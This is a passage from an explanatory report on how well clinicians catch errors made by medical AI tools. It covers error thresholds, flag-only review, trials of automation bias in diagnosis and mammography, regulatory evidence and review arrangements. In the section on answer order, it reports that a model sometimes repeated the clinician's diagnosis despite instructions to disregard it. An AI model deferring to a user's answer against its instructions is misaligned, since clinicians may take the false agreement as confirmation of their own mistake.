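When the tool's error rate is above that threshold, the worker should check just enough to let through errors in 0.85% of drafts, whether the tool errs in 2% of them or 20%. The best catch rate is therefore about 92% for a tool that errs in 10% of drafts, 58% for one that errs in 2% and 15% for one that errs in 1%. Until the tool is accurate enough for the worker to stop checking, improving it saves time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. The threshold is lower when errors do more harm. If a missed error were as bad as losing 100 hours of work instead of ten, checking would be worthwhile until the tool's error rate fell to about 0.08%. This calculation is hard to apply in medicine because someone must decide how many hours of staff time are equivalent to harm to a patient.

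A worker who overestimates the tool can also check too little. Under the same assumptions, someone who believes that a frequently wrong tool errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses about 33 minutes once the extra errors are counted. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking figures in company briefs. When he told it that the drafter erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently.

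Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, cites experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from software. They agreed with the software about 75% of the time when the experimenters described it as 60% accurate, and 82% of the time when they described it as 95% accurate. Tajima used these and similar results to simulate how accurate a tool for nurses would have to be. In the simulation, when novices did complex tasks, the tool had to be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10%, and at least 78% of the time to keep them below 20%.

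Tajima's main calculation assumes that a person who rejects the advice is always right, so it is the reviewed-error formula with no false overrides. At 89% accuracy, his simulated novices follow about 94% of recommendations, which means their catch rate is only about 6%. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative. Speed dating is very different from nursing, and he chose the effects of experience and task difficulty from theory.

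### Why flag-only review cannot recover missed cases

The formula assumes that someone reviews every output, but in flag-only review a person checks only the cases the tool flags. For example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity might screen 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have the disease.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 90 | 495 | 585 |
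| Not flagged and never reviewed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Reviewers see only the 585 patients the tool flagged, not the 10 it missed. Perfect reviewers would remove all 495 false alarms, but the process would still miss those 10. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 5% of the true cases they saw, it would miss another four or five. The whole process can't be more sensitive than the tool, so the tool has to be sensitive enough by itself. The hospital can tolerate more false alarms, as long as it has staff to check them.

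An overall error rate hides how often a tool misses people with the disease. The 10 missed patients are a tenth of those with the disease but only 0.1% of the 10,000, which is well below a 2% target. A tool that never flagged anyone would also meet that target, because it would be wrong in 1% of cases. A hospital therefore needs separate targets for patients with and without the disease.

Lowering the threshold for a flag finds more patients but gives reviewers more records to check. If it raised sensitivity to 97% and reduced specificity to 85%, the tool would miss 3 patients instead of 10, but reviewers would have 1,582 records to check instead of 585. Checking almost a thousand extra records to find seven more patients may be worthwhile for a treatable cancer and wasteful for a trial that already has plenty of candidates. Random checks of unflagged records are a poor substitute because,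 in the original example, staff would have to read about 2,400 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 missed patients.

A search for people with stage IV disease would miss the invented patient, because the stage field in her record contains "III".

A simulation from outside medicine illustrates how much it can matter whether staff check only what a tool flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examined the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. In the simulation, AI flags possible mistakes in applications before the state pays benefits, and staff check the flags. The software can detect a wage copied wrongly from a payslip, but not a job the applicant never mentioned. When staff checked only the flags, 19 of the 27 jurisdictions with payment error rates of 6% or more fell below 6%. The number rose to 26 when staff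 also searched cases without flags.

These simulation results are based on the assumption that staff correct 80% of the real errors that the software flags. Reducing that to 60% lowered the totals to 17 and 24. Changing which kinds of error the software could detect had a larger effect on flag-only review, which then succeeded in anywhere from 14 to all 27 jurisdictions.

### The cost of checking

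At five minutes a record, reviewing the 585 flagged patients would take about 49 hours, and reviewing all 10,000 would take about 833, so hospitals have reason to review only the flagged ones. They could also save time by using a tool that gives a confidence level for each output and reviewing only the less certain outputs.

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much review staff could skip on financial services documents while keeping remaining errors within a 1% limit. When the tool gave no confidence, staff had no basis for choosing what to skip and had to review everything. When it had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also check its own work reduced the share to 44%, and errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20. But for summaries of long documents,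 the tool's confidence gave almost no indication of which statements were wrong.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied the same idea to a clinical task, although their framework is a general one for businesses. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury after a CT scan. The systems' less confident answers would go to a clinician. If the process accepts a share c of answers without review, a of those are right, and reviewers get h of the remaining cases right, then:

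final accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 76% of final answers would be right required clinicians to review 39% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 30% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

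No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. Much of the result depends on this assumption, which meant that no arrangement they tested could exceed 90% accuracy, however good the AI. They calculated that to reach the 76% target, reviewers would have to be right 66% of the time with GPT-5.5 but 89% of the time with GPT-5.6-Luna, so GPT-5.6-Luna would miss the target if real clinicians were only slightly less accurate than assumed. GLM-5.2 would have missed it even with perfect reviewers, because they would have seen only 11% of its cases.

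Some medical studies make a stronger assumption. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) estimates how well a physician and software together would detect brain bleeds if the physician accepted every true finding from the software and rejected every false alarm (a catch rate of 100%). The study describes its result as an idealised upper bound, and a hospital choosing software should treat it as one.

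### The evidence regulators ask for

No one reviews an autonomous tool's output, so the tool's error rate is the final error rate. Showing that this rate is low takes many cases. Lijo calculates that 352 checked outputs with no errors are needed to be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below 0.85%.

IDx-DR is the standard example of an autonomous medical tool. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can lead to blindness. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites in 2017. Clinic staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after four hours of training. Professional photographers took wider images and a second type of scan, which an independent centre used to judge the results. In April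 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

The sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity 90.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues say these exceeded endpoints of 85% and 82.5%, but the trial formally tested only whether the true values were above 75% and 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity began at 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity was above 85%.

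It can be reasonable to use IDx-DR without a reviewer even though it misses about 13% of cases. Fewer than half of people with diabetes had the recommended eye examinations, and in earlier studies ophthalmologists found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. IDx-DR also detected all 16 participants with the most advanced form of the disease. Under this flag-only review, an eye specialist then examines everyone the tool flags, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, not unnecessary treatment. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, which is unusual.

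Newer systems have had to meet different goals. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three trials of AEYE-DS in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The FDA cleared AEYE-DS for a desktop camera in 2022 and for a handheld one in 2024. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

| Trial | Sensitivity goal | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity goal | Specificity (95% interval) |
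|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, 2017 | 75% in the formal test | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 77.5% in the formal test | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |
| AEYE-DS, desktop camera, 2020–2021 | 82% | 93% (83–97%) | 87% | 91% (88–94%) |
| AEYE-DS, handheld camera, 2023 | 82% | 93% (80–97%) | 87% | 89% (85–92%) |

The newer system looks more accurate, but the trials had different participants, and the intervals for the handheld camera extend below both goals. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) reports that the FDA also advised on the endpoints for a handheld successor to IDx-DR. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, whose product competes with it, give its sensitivity as 81% and specificity as 82%. They also report that the two systems authorised before theirs accounted for less than 0.1% of US retinopathy screenings, so FDA authorisation has not led to wide use.

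The US exemption excludes image readers. Advisory tools that qualify for it don't need a comparable trial, and none of its four criteria sets a minimum sensitivity, specificity or catch rate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't set a catch rate either. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI treats greater autonomy as a source of greater risk, which suggests that autonomous tools will continue to need stronger evidence.

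A tool can reasonably be less accurate if a reviewer will correct its errors, but how much less depends on how many the reviewer corrects. A tool that errs in 7.7% of cases meets a 2% error target if reviewers catch 80% of its errors and wrongly change 0.5% of its correct outputs. If they catch only 25%, the final error rate is about 6%, three times the target. In the United States, a developer can sell an exempt advisory tool without finding out whether reviewers catch closer to 80% or 25% of its errors.

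## How often do clinicians catch a tool's mistakes?

In experiments with planted or known mistakes, reviewers caught from about 20% to about 90% of them, depending largely on the reviewers' experience and how obvious the mistake was. Other experiments, including the most relevant randomised trial, show only how much wrong advice lowers clinicians' scores.

### A trial of wrong diagnostic advice

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a trial to measure how readily physicians accept wrong answers from ChatGPT. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written patient descriptions) and could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each, alongside the usual reference sources. For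 half of the physicians, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations, and the other half got all six unaltered. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that participants given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

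Those averages are 11.6 points apart, but the trial's stated result is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other things that affect scores. Adjustment also widened the gap in how often physicians put the correct diagnosis first, from 14.4 points (90.5% against 76.1%) to 18.3. With only 22 physicians in each group, one could easily have slightly stronger diagnosticians by chance, and correcting for that can move an estimate by a few points.

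Even the adjusted figure understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the vignettes were equally hard and the physicians in that group did as well as the control group on the three unaltered ones, they averaged about 62% on the altered ones, about 23 points below the control group. The drop was probably larger among physicians who opened the recommendations, since those who never opened them could not be misled by them.

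The control group had correct advice, and no group worked without ChatGPT. The trial therefore measures how much worse wrong advice is than right advice, not whether physicians are better off with the tool. It doesn't yield a catch rate either, since a physician who reached the right diagnosis may never have seen the wrong recommendation. And because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped. (A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested cues about accuracy as another remedy.)

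Experiments that include a baseline without AI can show the net effect of AI advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects held steady, the feedback would help on balance as long as the AI was right in more than about a quarter of cases. Students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so it would have to be right in more than about 42% of cases to help them on balance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that found the same pattern, in which wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline.

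Average accuracy can improve even when many people do worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change. The students seem to have noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved.

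### Wrong advice about images

Radiology experiments come closer to measuring how often clinicians catch errors, because the radiologist sees every suggestion and each image has a reference answer. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists thought was from a new AI product but the researchers had chosen. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

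These results give both rates in the formula for reviewed error. The least experienced radiologists caught about 20% of the wrong suggestions and gave a wrong grade to about 20% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion. Accepting every suggestion would have produced a wrong grade for 30% of those 40 mammograms. By the formula, review by the least experienced radiologists raises that error rate to 38%, and review by the most experienced lowers it only to 29%. Much of the false override rate may be ordinary disagreement about grades, which would occur without AI.

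A newer experiment found radiologists harder to mislead. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with help from a working AI model, after secretly shifting 30% of its grades by one category. The radiologists followed the altered grade in 65 of 180 readings (36%) when they saw it before deciding, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. When they saw it after a first reading, they switched from a correct grade to the altered one in 61 of 180 (34%). They therefore resisted about two-thirds of the altered grades, but they may have caught fewer, because a radiologist can reject one wrong grade and choose another.

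People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels, so distrusting software in particular would not solve the problem.

### How much experience helps

In Pesapane's experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed the altered grade in 41.7% of readings when it appeared first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. Each group had only two radiologists, so the difference is a rough estimate.

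Experience mattered more in a study of software that looks for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans. On half of the scans, commercial software had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The three least experienced readers rated the spot as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software's mark, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the mark.

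The same software helped the inexperienced readers find true aneurysms. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the study was so small that the drop in specificity could be due to chance. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the software had marked, even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. Reviewers may therefore notice some of the errors they leave uncorrected.

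In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found that wrong AI estimates misled early-stage radiology residents far more than advanced ones. They gave 20 residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong. For cancers whose risk the AI had underestimated, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. More advanced residents, who had completed a breast imaging rotation, chose correctly in 91% of cases when the estimate was right and 89% when it was wrong.

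The wrong estimates in that study differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. An advanced resident who understood the description could see that the number didn't fit, and the advanced residents' median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 to 1. The errors in Pesapane's study were shifts of a single category, which were much harder to notice, and this may be why experience helped his radiologists less.

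### Findings the tool missed

When a tool misses a finding, it displays nothing for the reviewer to question, unlike when it gives a wrong grade. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied this with ten readers from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, assessed them again with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The software had missed 14 cancers in the set. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Eye tracking also showed that they searched slightly less with the software, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

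The readers could see every image and could have found most of the cancers the tool missed. A hospital that assumed they would catch 71% of those cancers, based on their sensitivity when reading unaided, would have overestimated the catch rate by 32 percentage points.

On the 14 normal mammograms in the set that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists handle false marks well, but the readers still wanted to recall about six in ten of these women. Every reader did the unaided round first, so a general shift towards recalling fewer women could account for part of both changes. However, the researchers told Hall that the readers' eye movements changed only where the software was wrong. They also acknowledged that they had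 tested one vendor's software on readers with little experience of AI.

Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors reduce missed cancers first, because readers may dismiss false marks. But dismissing them takes time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median reading time of 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

Readers do better when the missed finding is easier to see. In the study of brain bleeds on CT scans described earlier, the radiologists found at least 33 (73%) of the 45 bleeds that the software missed.

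### Errors in drafted text

In the study of AI-drafted patient messages mentioned earlier, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors. The physicians could edit a draft before sending it, and the researchers checked whether their edits removed the error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. However, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

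Human review can work much better for clinical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review, which would mean that reviewers removed about 88% of them. A misheard word often looks wrong on the page, but the paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. The invented patient's outdated stage is hard to spot for the same reason.

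The table gives the results that can be used to calculate a catch rate for planted errors or known misses. Any correct final answer counts as a catch, even if the reviewer ignored the tool.

| Task | Reviewers | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading mammograms with invented suggestions | Least experienced radiologists | 20% | 20% |
| Grading mammograms with invented suggestions | Most experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% |
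| Grading mammograms with AI grades shifted by one category | Six breast radiologists | At most about 65% | Not reported |
| Finding cancers that software missed | Ten screening readers | 39% | Does not apply |
| Choosing the next step with an AI risk estimate | Early-stage residents | 45% | 23% |
| Choosing the next step with an AI risk estimate | Advanced residents | 89% | 9% |
| Editing drafted replies to patients | 20 primary care physicians | About 33% | Not reported |

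Only the advanced residents exceeded the 80% catch rate used in the earlier calculation. But they were wrong in 9% of cases where the AI was right, so no tool they reviewed could meet a 2% error target on cases like these.

### Rejecting correct advice

Some of the false overrides in the table are mistakes the reviewer would have made anyway. To show that clinicians underuse good advice, a study has to show that the advice was available and that they rejected it.

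The best-known evidence on how often clinicians catch a tool's mistakes is indirect. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose vignettes using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They may also have asked poor questions and never received the correct suggestions. The trial tested neither explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of GPT-4 on patient care tasks found a modest improvement.

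Radiologists who overrule software are often right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 occasions when at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with software that looks for fractures in children with brittle bones. The radiologists were right in 76 of them. This count excludes radiologists who disagreed alone or in a small minority, who may have been wrong more often. It also excludes software errors that most of the radiologists accepted, so it doesn't show what share of the software's errors radiologists catch.

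Radiologists may also be more willing to overrule software than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader gave an opinion after a first reading by either AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had done that reading. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because, at the threshold used, it raised more false alarms than a human first reader.

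Prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses, and doctors dismiss many of the warnings. The share they dismiss is an override rate, not a false override rate, because it can include warnings they were right to ignore, such as those that don't matter for a particular patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes the same point about AI advice generally. An override rate near zero could mean that clinicians accept everything, that the tool is accurate, or that the workflow gives them no way to disagree. A high rate may reflect alert fatigue, where clinicians dismiss alerts because there are so many, rather than careful checking.

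An override rate alone doesn't measure how well clinicians catch a tool's mistakes. For example, in an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays, the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. A doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time but would also have dismissed every true case the model found. To learn the false override rate, a hospital would have to review the dismissed alerts and determine which patients had sepsis.

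### Does long use weaken unaided skill?

Clinicians who use a tool for years may get worse at working without it. This would mainly reduce how often they catch findings the tool missed, because they can only catch those by looking without its help.

The main evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four colonoscopy centres in Poland, which *Augmentation or erosion?* appraises. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced detection software with those performed without AI in the three months after. The endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

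The main objection is that the patients weren't randomised, so the two groups may have differed. If endoscopists used the software for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Seasonal changes or an existing downward trend could also have contributed, and the comparison covered only three months on either side. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors (odds ratio 0.69), but adjustment can't remove unrecorded differences.

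Even a real fall in unaided detection might not mean a loss of skill. Endoscopists who are used to prompts may search less hard when the software is off, a habit they could perhaps correct quickly. Losing the ability to recognise an adenoma would be more serious. The study can't distinguish between these explanations or show how long the effect lasts. A better study would track unaided detection for several years at centres that adopt the software at different times.

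The software also has benefits to weigh against any loss. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, it raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Patients whose endoscopist uses the software are therefore probably better off, even if the Polish result is right. The loss would affect people who have a colonoscopy without the software and those whose adenomas it misses.

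The Polish endoscopists had learned to find adenomas before the software arrived, but trainees who use such tools from the start may never learn to work well without them. AuntMinnie quotes the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser, who asks in an editorial on the NHS eye-tracking study for research into how automation bias affects learning.

### How closely the experiments resemble clinical work

Wrong outputs were much more common in these experiments than a hospital should expect from a tool in use. They made up 22% of the drafted messages, 30% of the suggested grades in both mammogram experiments and nearly half of the cases in the NHS study. Readers who notice several bad suggestions may become suspicious and catch more errors, which would make the catch rate lower in routine work, where errors are rarer. But Pesapane chose plausible shifts, and routine errors may include more that are easy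 to spot. His team presents its results as evidence that wrong advice sways radiologists, not as an estimate of how often it does so in screening.

A doctor reading a vignette also cannot ask another question, examine the patient again or wait for a test result, any of which could expose a wrong suggestion. Most randomised studies of language models for diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. On the other hand, the participants had no other patients waiting, and nobody came to harm if they accepted a wrong answer. Vignettes are more realistic for a research coordinator who works only from records, although the six in the Qazi trial were short and a cancer patient's record can run to hundreds of pages.

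Routine records have the opposite weakness, because they show what clinicians did but not whether they were right. The falling rejection rate for lung clots, described earlier, therefore does not measure how often clinicians caught the tool's mistakes. To calculate a catch rate from routine work, a hospital would have to recheck the outputs its staff accepted as well as those they changed.

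## Which ways of arranging review catch more errors?

Randomised trials support two arrangements. In one trial, physicians did better when doubtful AI advice came with a warning. In Swedish breast screening, radiologists found more cancers, without more false alarms, when software decided which mammograms needed a second reader. Another trial compared giving AI advice before and after the clinician's own assessment, but it was too small to show which is better. The case for withdrawing review in stages, as Utah is doing with AI prescribing, relies on argument and early results from a pilot with no comparison group.

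The trials mostly measured test scores and cancers found rather than the share of errors that reviewers caught. This is common in the field. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task, not what happened to patients.

### Warnings about doubtful advice

A wrong recommendation usually looks just like a right one. The team that ran the trial of erroneous ChatGPT advice has since tested a way to make the difference visible (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026). All 72 physicians in this second trial had been trained to use language models. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

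One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, and the second was a percentage and a traffic light for the specific case. According to the trial's registration entry, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that level but below 100%, and green meant all three models gave 100%.

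Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to the trial's abstract. That score covers all six cases, so if the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores on the three cases with wrong advice by about 15 points. In the team's first trial, wrong advice in three of six cases lowered the overall score by 14.0 points, so the cues may have recovered about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the confidence interval is wide enough that the true benefit could be small.

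The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show whether the traffic light helped or whether a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes would have been enough. This matters for cost because a hospital can display a fixed accuracy figure for almost nothing, while the traffic light needs three more model runs for every recommendation.

The light also depends on the rating models giving low ratings to wrong advice. In the trial, the researchers introduced the errors, and a model may easily detect a mistake that it would not have made. In routine use, the errors would come from ChatGPT. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, is the model that wrote the advice, so it would probably rate its own wrong answers highly. The other two come from different companies, but all three were trained on much of the same text and may fail on the same difficult cases.

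Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If GPT-5.1 rates a wrong answer at 95% and the other two models rate it at 60%, the average is about 72% and the light is red. If all three share the error and rate the answer at 95%, the light is orange. Many correct answers would also get an orange light, since green requires complete certainty from every model.

A light that stays orange or green when the advice is wrong can do harm if it reassures the doctor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that doctors catch 40% of errors without a light. With the light, they catch 70% of the errors marked red and 20% of the rest. If the light turns red for 80% of errors, doctors catch 60% overall. If it turns red for only 40%, they catch 40%, the same as without the light. A hospital could check how often the light turns red for errors by collecting real errors from its own tool and counting how many the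 rating models mark red.

This kind of warning would fail for the invented lung cancer patient if the rating models read only her oncologist's first note, because all three would find "stage III" there and agree with it. To detect the error, they would need her biopsy result, and so would any check placed between the extraction tool and the trial matcher.

### Whether the clinician or the AI answers first

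In theory, a clinician who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer should be harder to mislead. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in 70 US physicians, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each written case into the system and read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted in the case and their answers, and then decided whether to revise them. The system could also compare the two sets of diagnoses and critique each diagnosis.

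The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%. After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, the gap was 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect care. The confidence interval for that difference ran from 1.1 to 16 points, but this was one of several comparisons, so the result needs confirmation.

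Both groups did better than physicians without AI, who scored 75%. The trial had no separate control group, so the 75% comes from the AI-second group's own first answers. Some of that group's improvement from 75% to 82% could come from taking a second look at the case rather than from the AI.

The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order catches more of them. It does show that AI advice sometimes made answers worse. In the AI-second group, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. A hospital could detect such changes among its own staff only if clinicians recorded an answer before seeing the AI's analysis. That is a practical argument for the AI-second order, even if average scores are no better.

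In Pesapane's mammogram experiment, which included planted errors, it made little difference whether clinicians saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. Committing to an answer first may therefore protect clinicians less than the theory suggests.

When clinicians answer first, their answers can also influence the AI. In this trial, the source of the 58 cases mentioned earlier, the model tended to repeat the diagnoses of clinicians who had answered first. Its suggested next steps also covered all of the clinician's in 52% of cases when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first. The model sometimes followed the clinician despite instructions to disregard the clinician's answer. If a tool repeats a doctor's mistake, the doctor may take the agreement as confirmation.

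A hospital could avoid this by giving the model the case without the clinician's answer, then showing the two answers together once both were complete. The trial did not test this arrangement.

According to Qian's *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of human–AI teams in health care found that simultaneous review worked better than a sequential hand-off. In simultaneous review, clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment. Qian gives the direction of the difference but not its size, so it is a weak basis for redesigning a workflow. If the meta-analysis compared the two arrangements across different studies, the tasks may also have differed. For example, simultaneous review might be more common in image reading, where AI may help more anyway.

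The finding doesn't clearly favour either order in the Everett trial, because physicians in both groups could eventually consider the AI's answer and their own together. Better average performance also doesn't mean that simultaneous review catches more errors. An arrangement could raise overall accuracy because the tool is usually right, and still make the tool's mistakes harder to catch. When the NHS readers could see the software's marks, they found fewer of the cancers it had missed.

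Liu and colleagues also found, according to Qian, that teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, in studies comparing clinicians alone, language models alone and clinicians using the models, the last group did not always outperform the models alone. Likewise, in the Everett trial, GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, and neither group of physicians did significantly better or worse. When review does not improve a tool's performance, the reviewers' corrections and false overrides are roughly cancelling out.

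### Giving high-risk cases a second reader

Some cases can also get more review than others. The best test of this is MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial introduced earlier. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the software gave mammograms risk scores from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 had the usual second reader. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Reading work fell by 44%, so only a small minority of scans can have had a second reading.

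The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Some grow quickly and were not visible at screening, while others were visible but missed by the radiologists. Counting interval cancers therefore reveals errors that nobody noticed at the time, including cancers that the software had scored as low risk. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports the results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the total numbers of interval cancers.

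| | AI-supported screening | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
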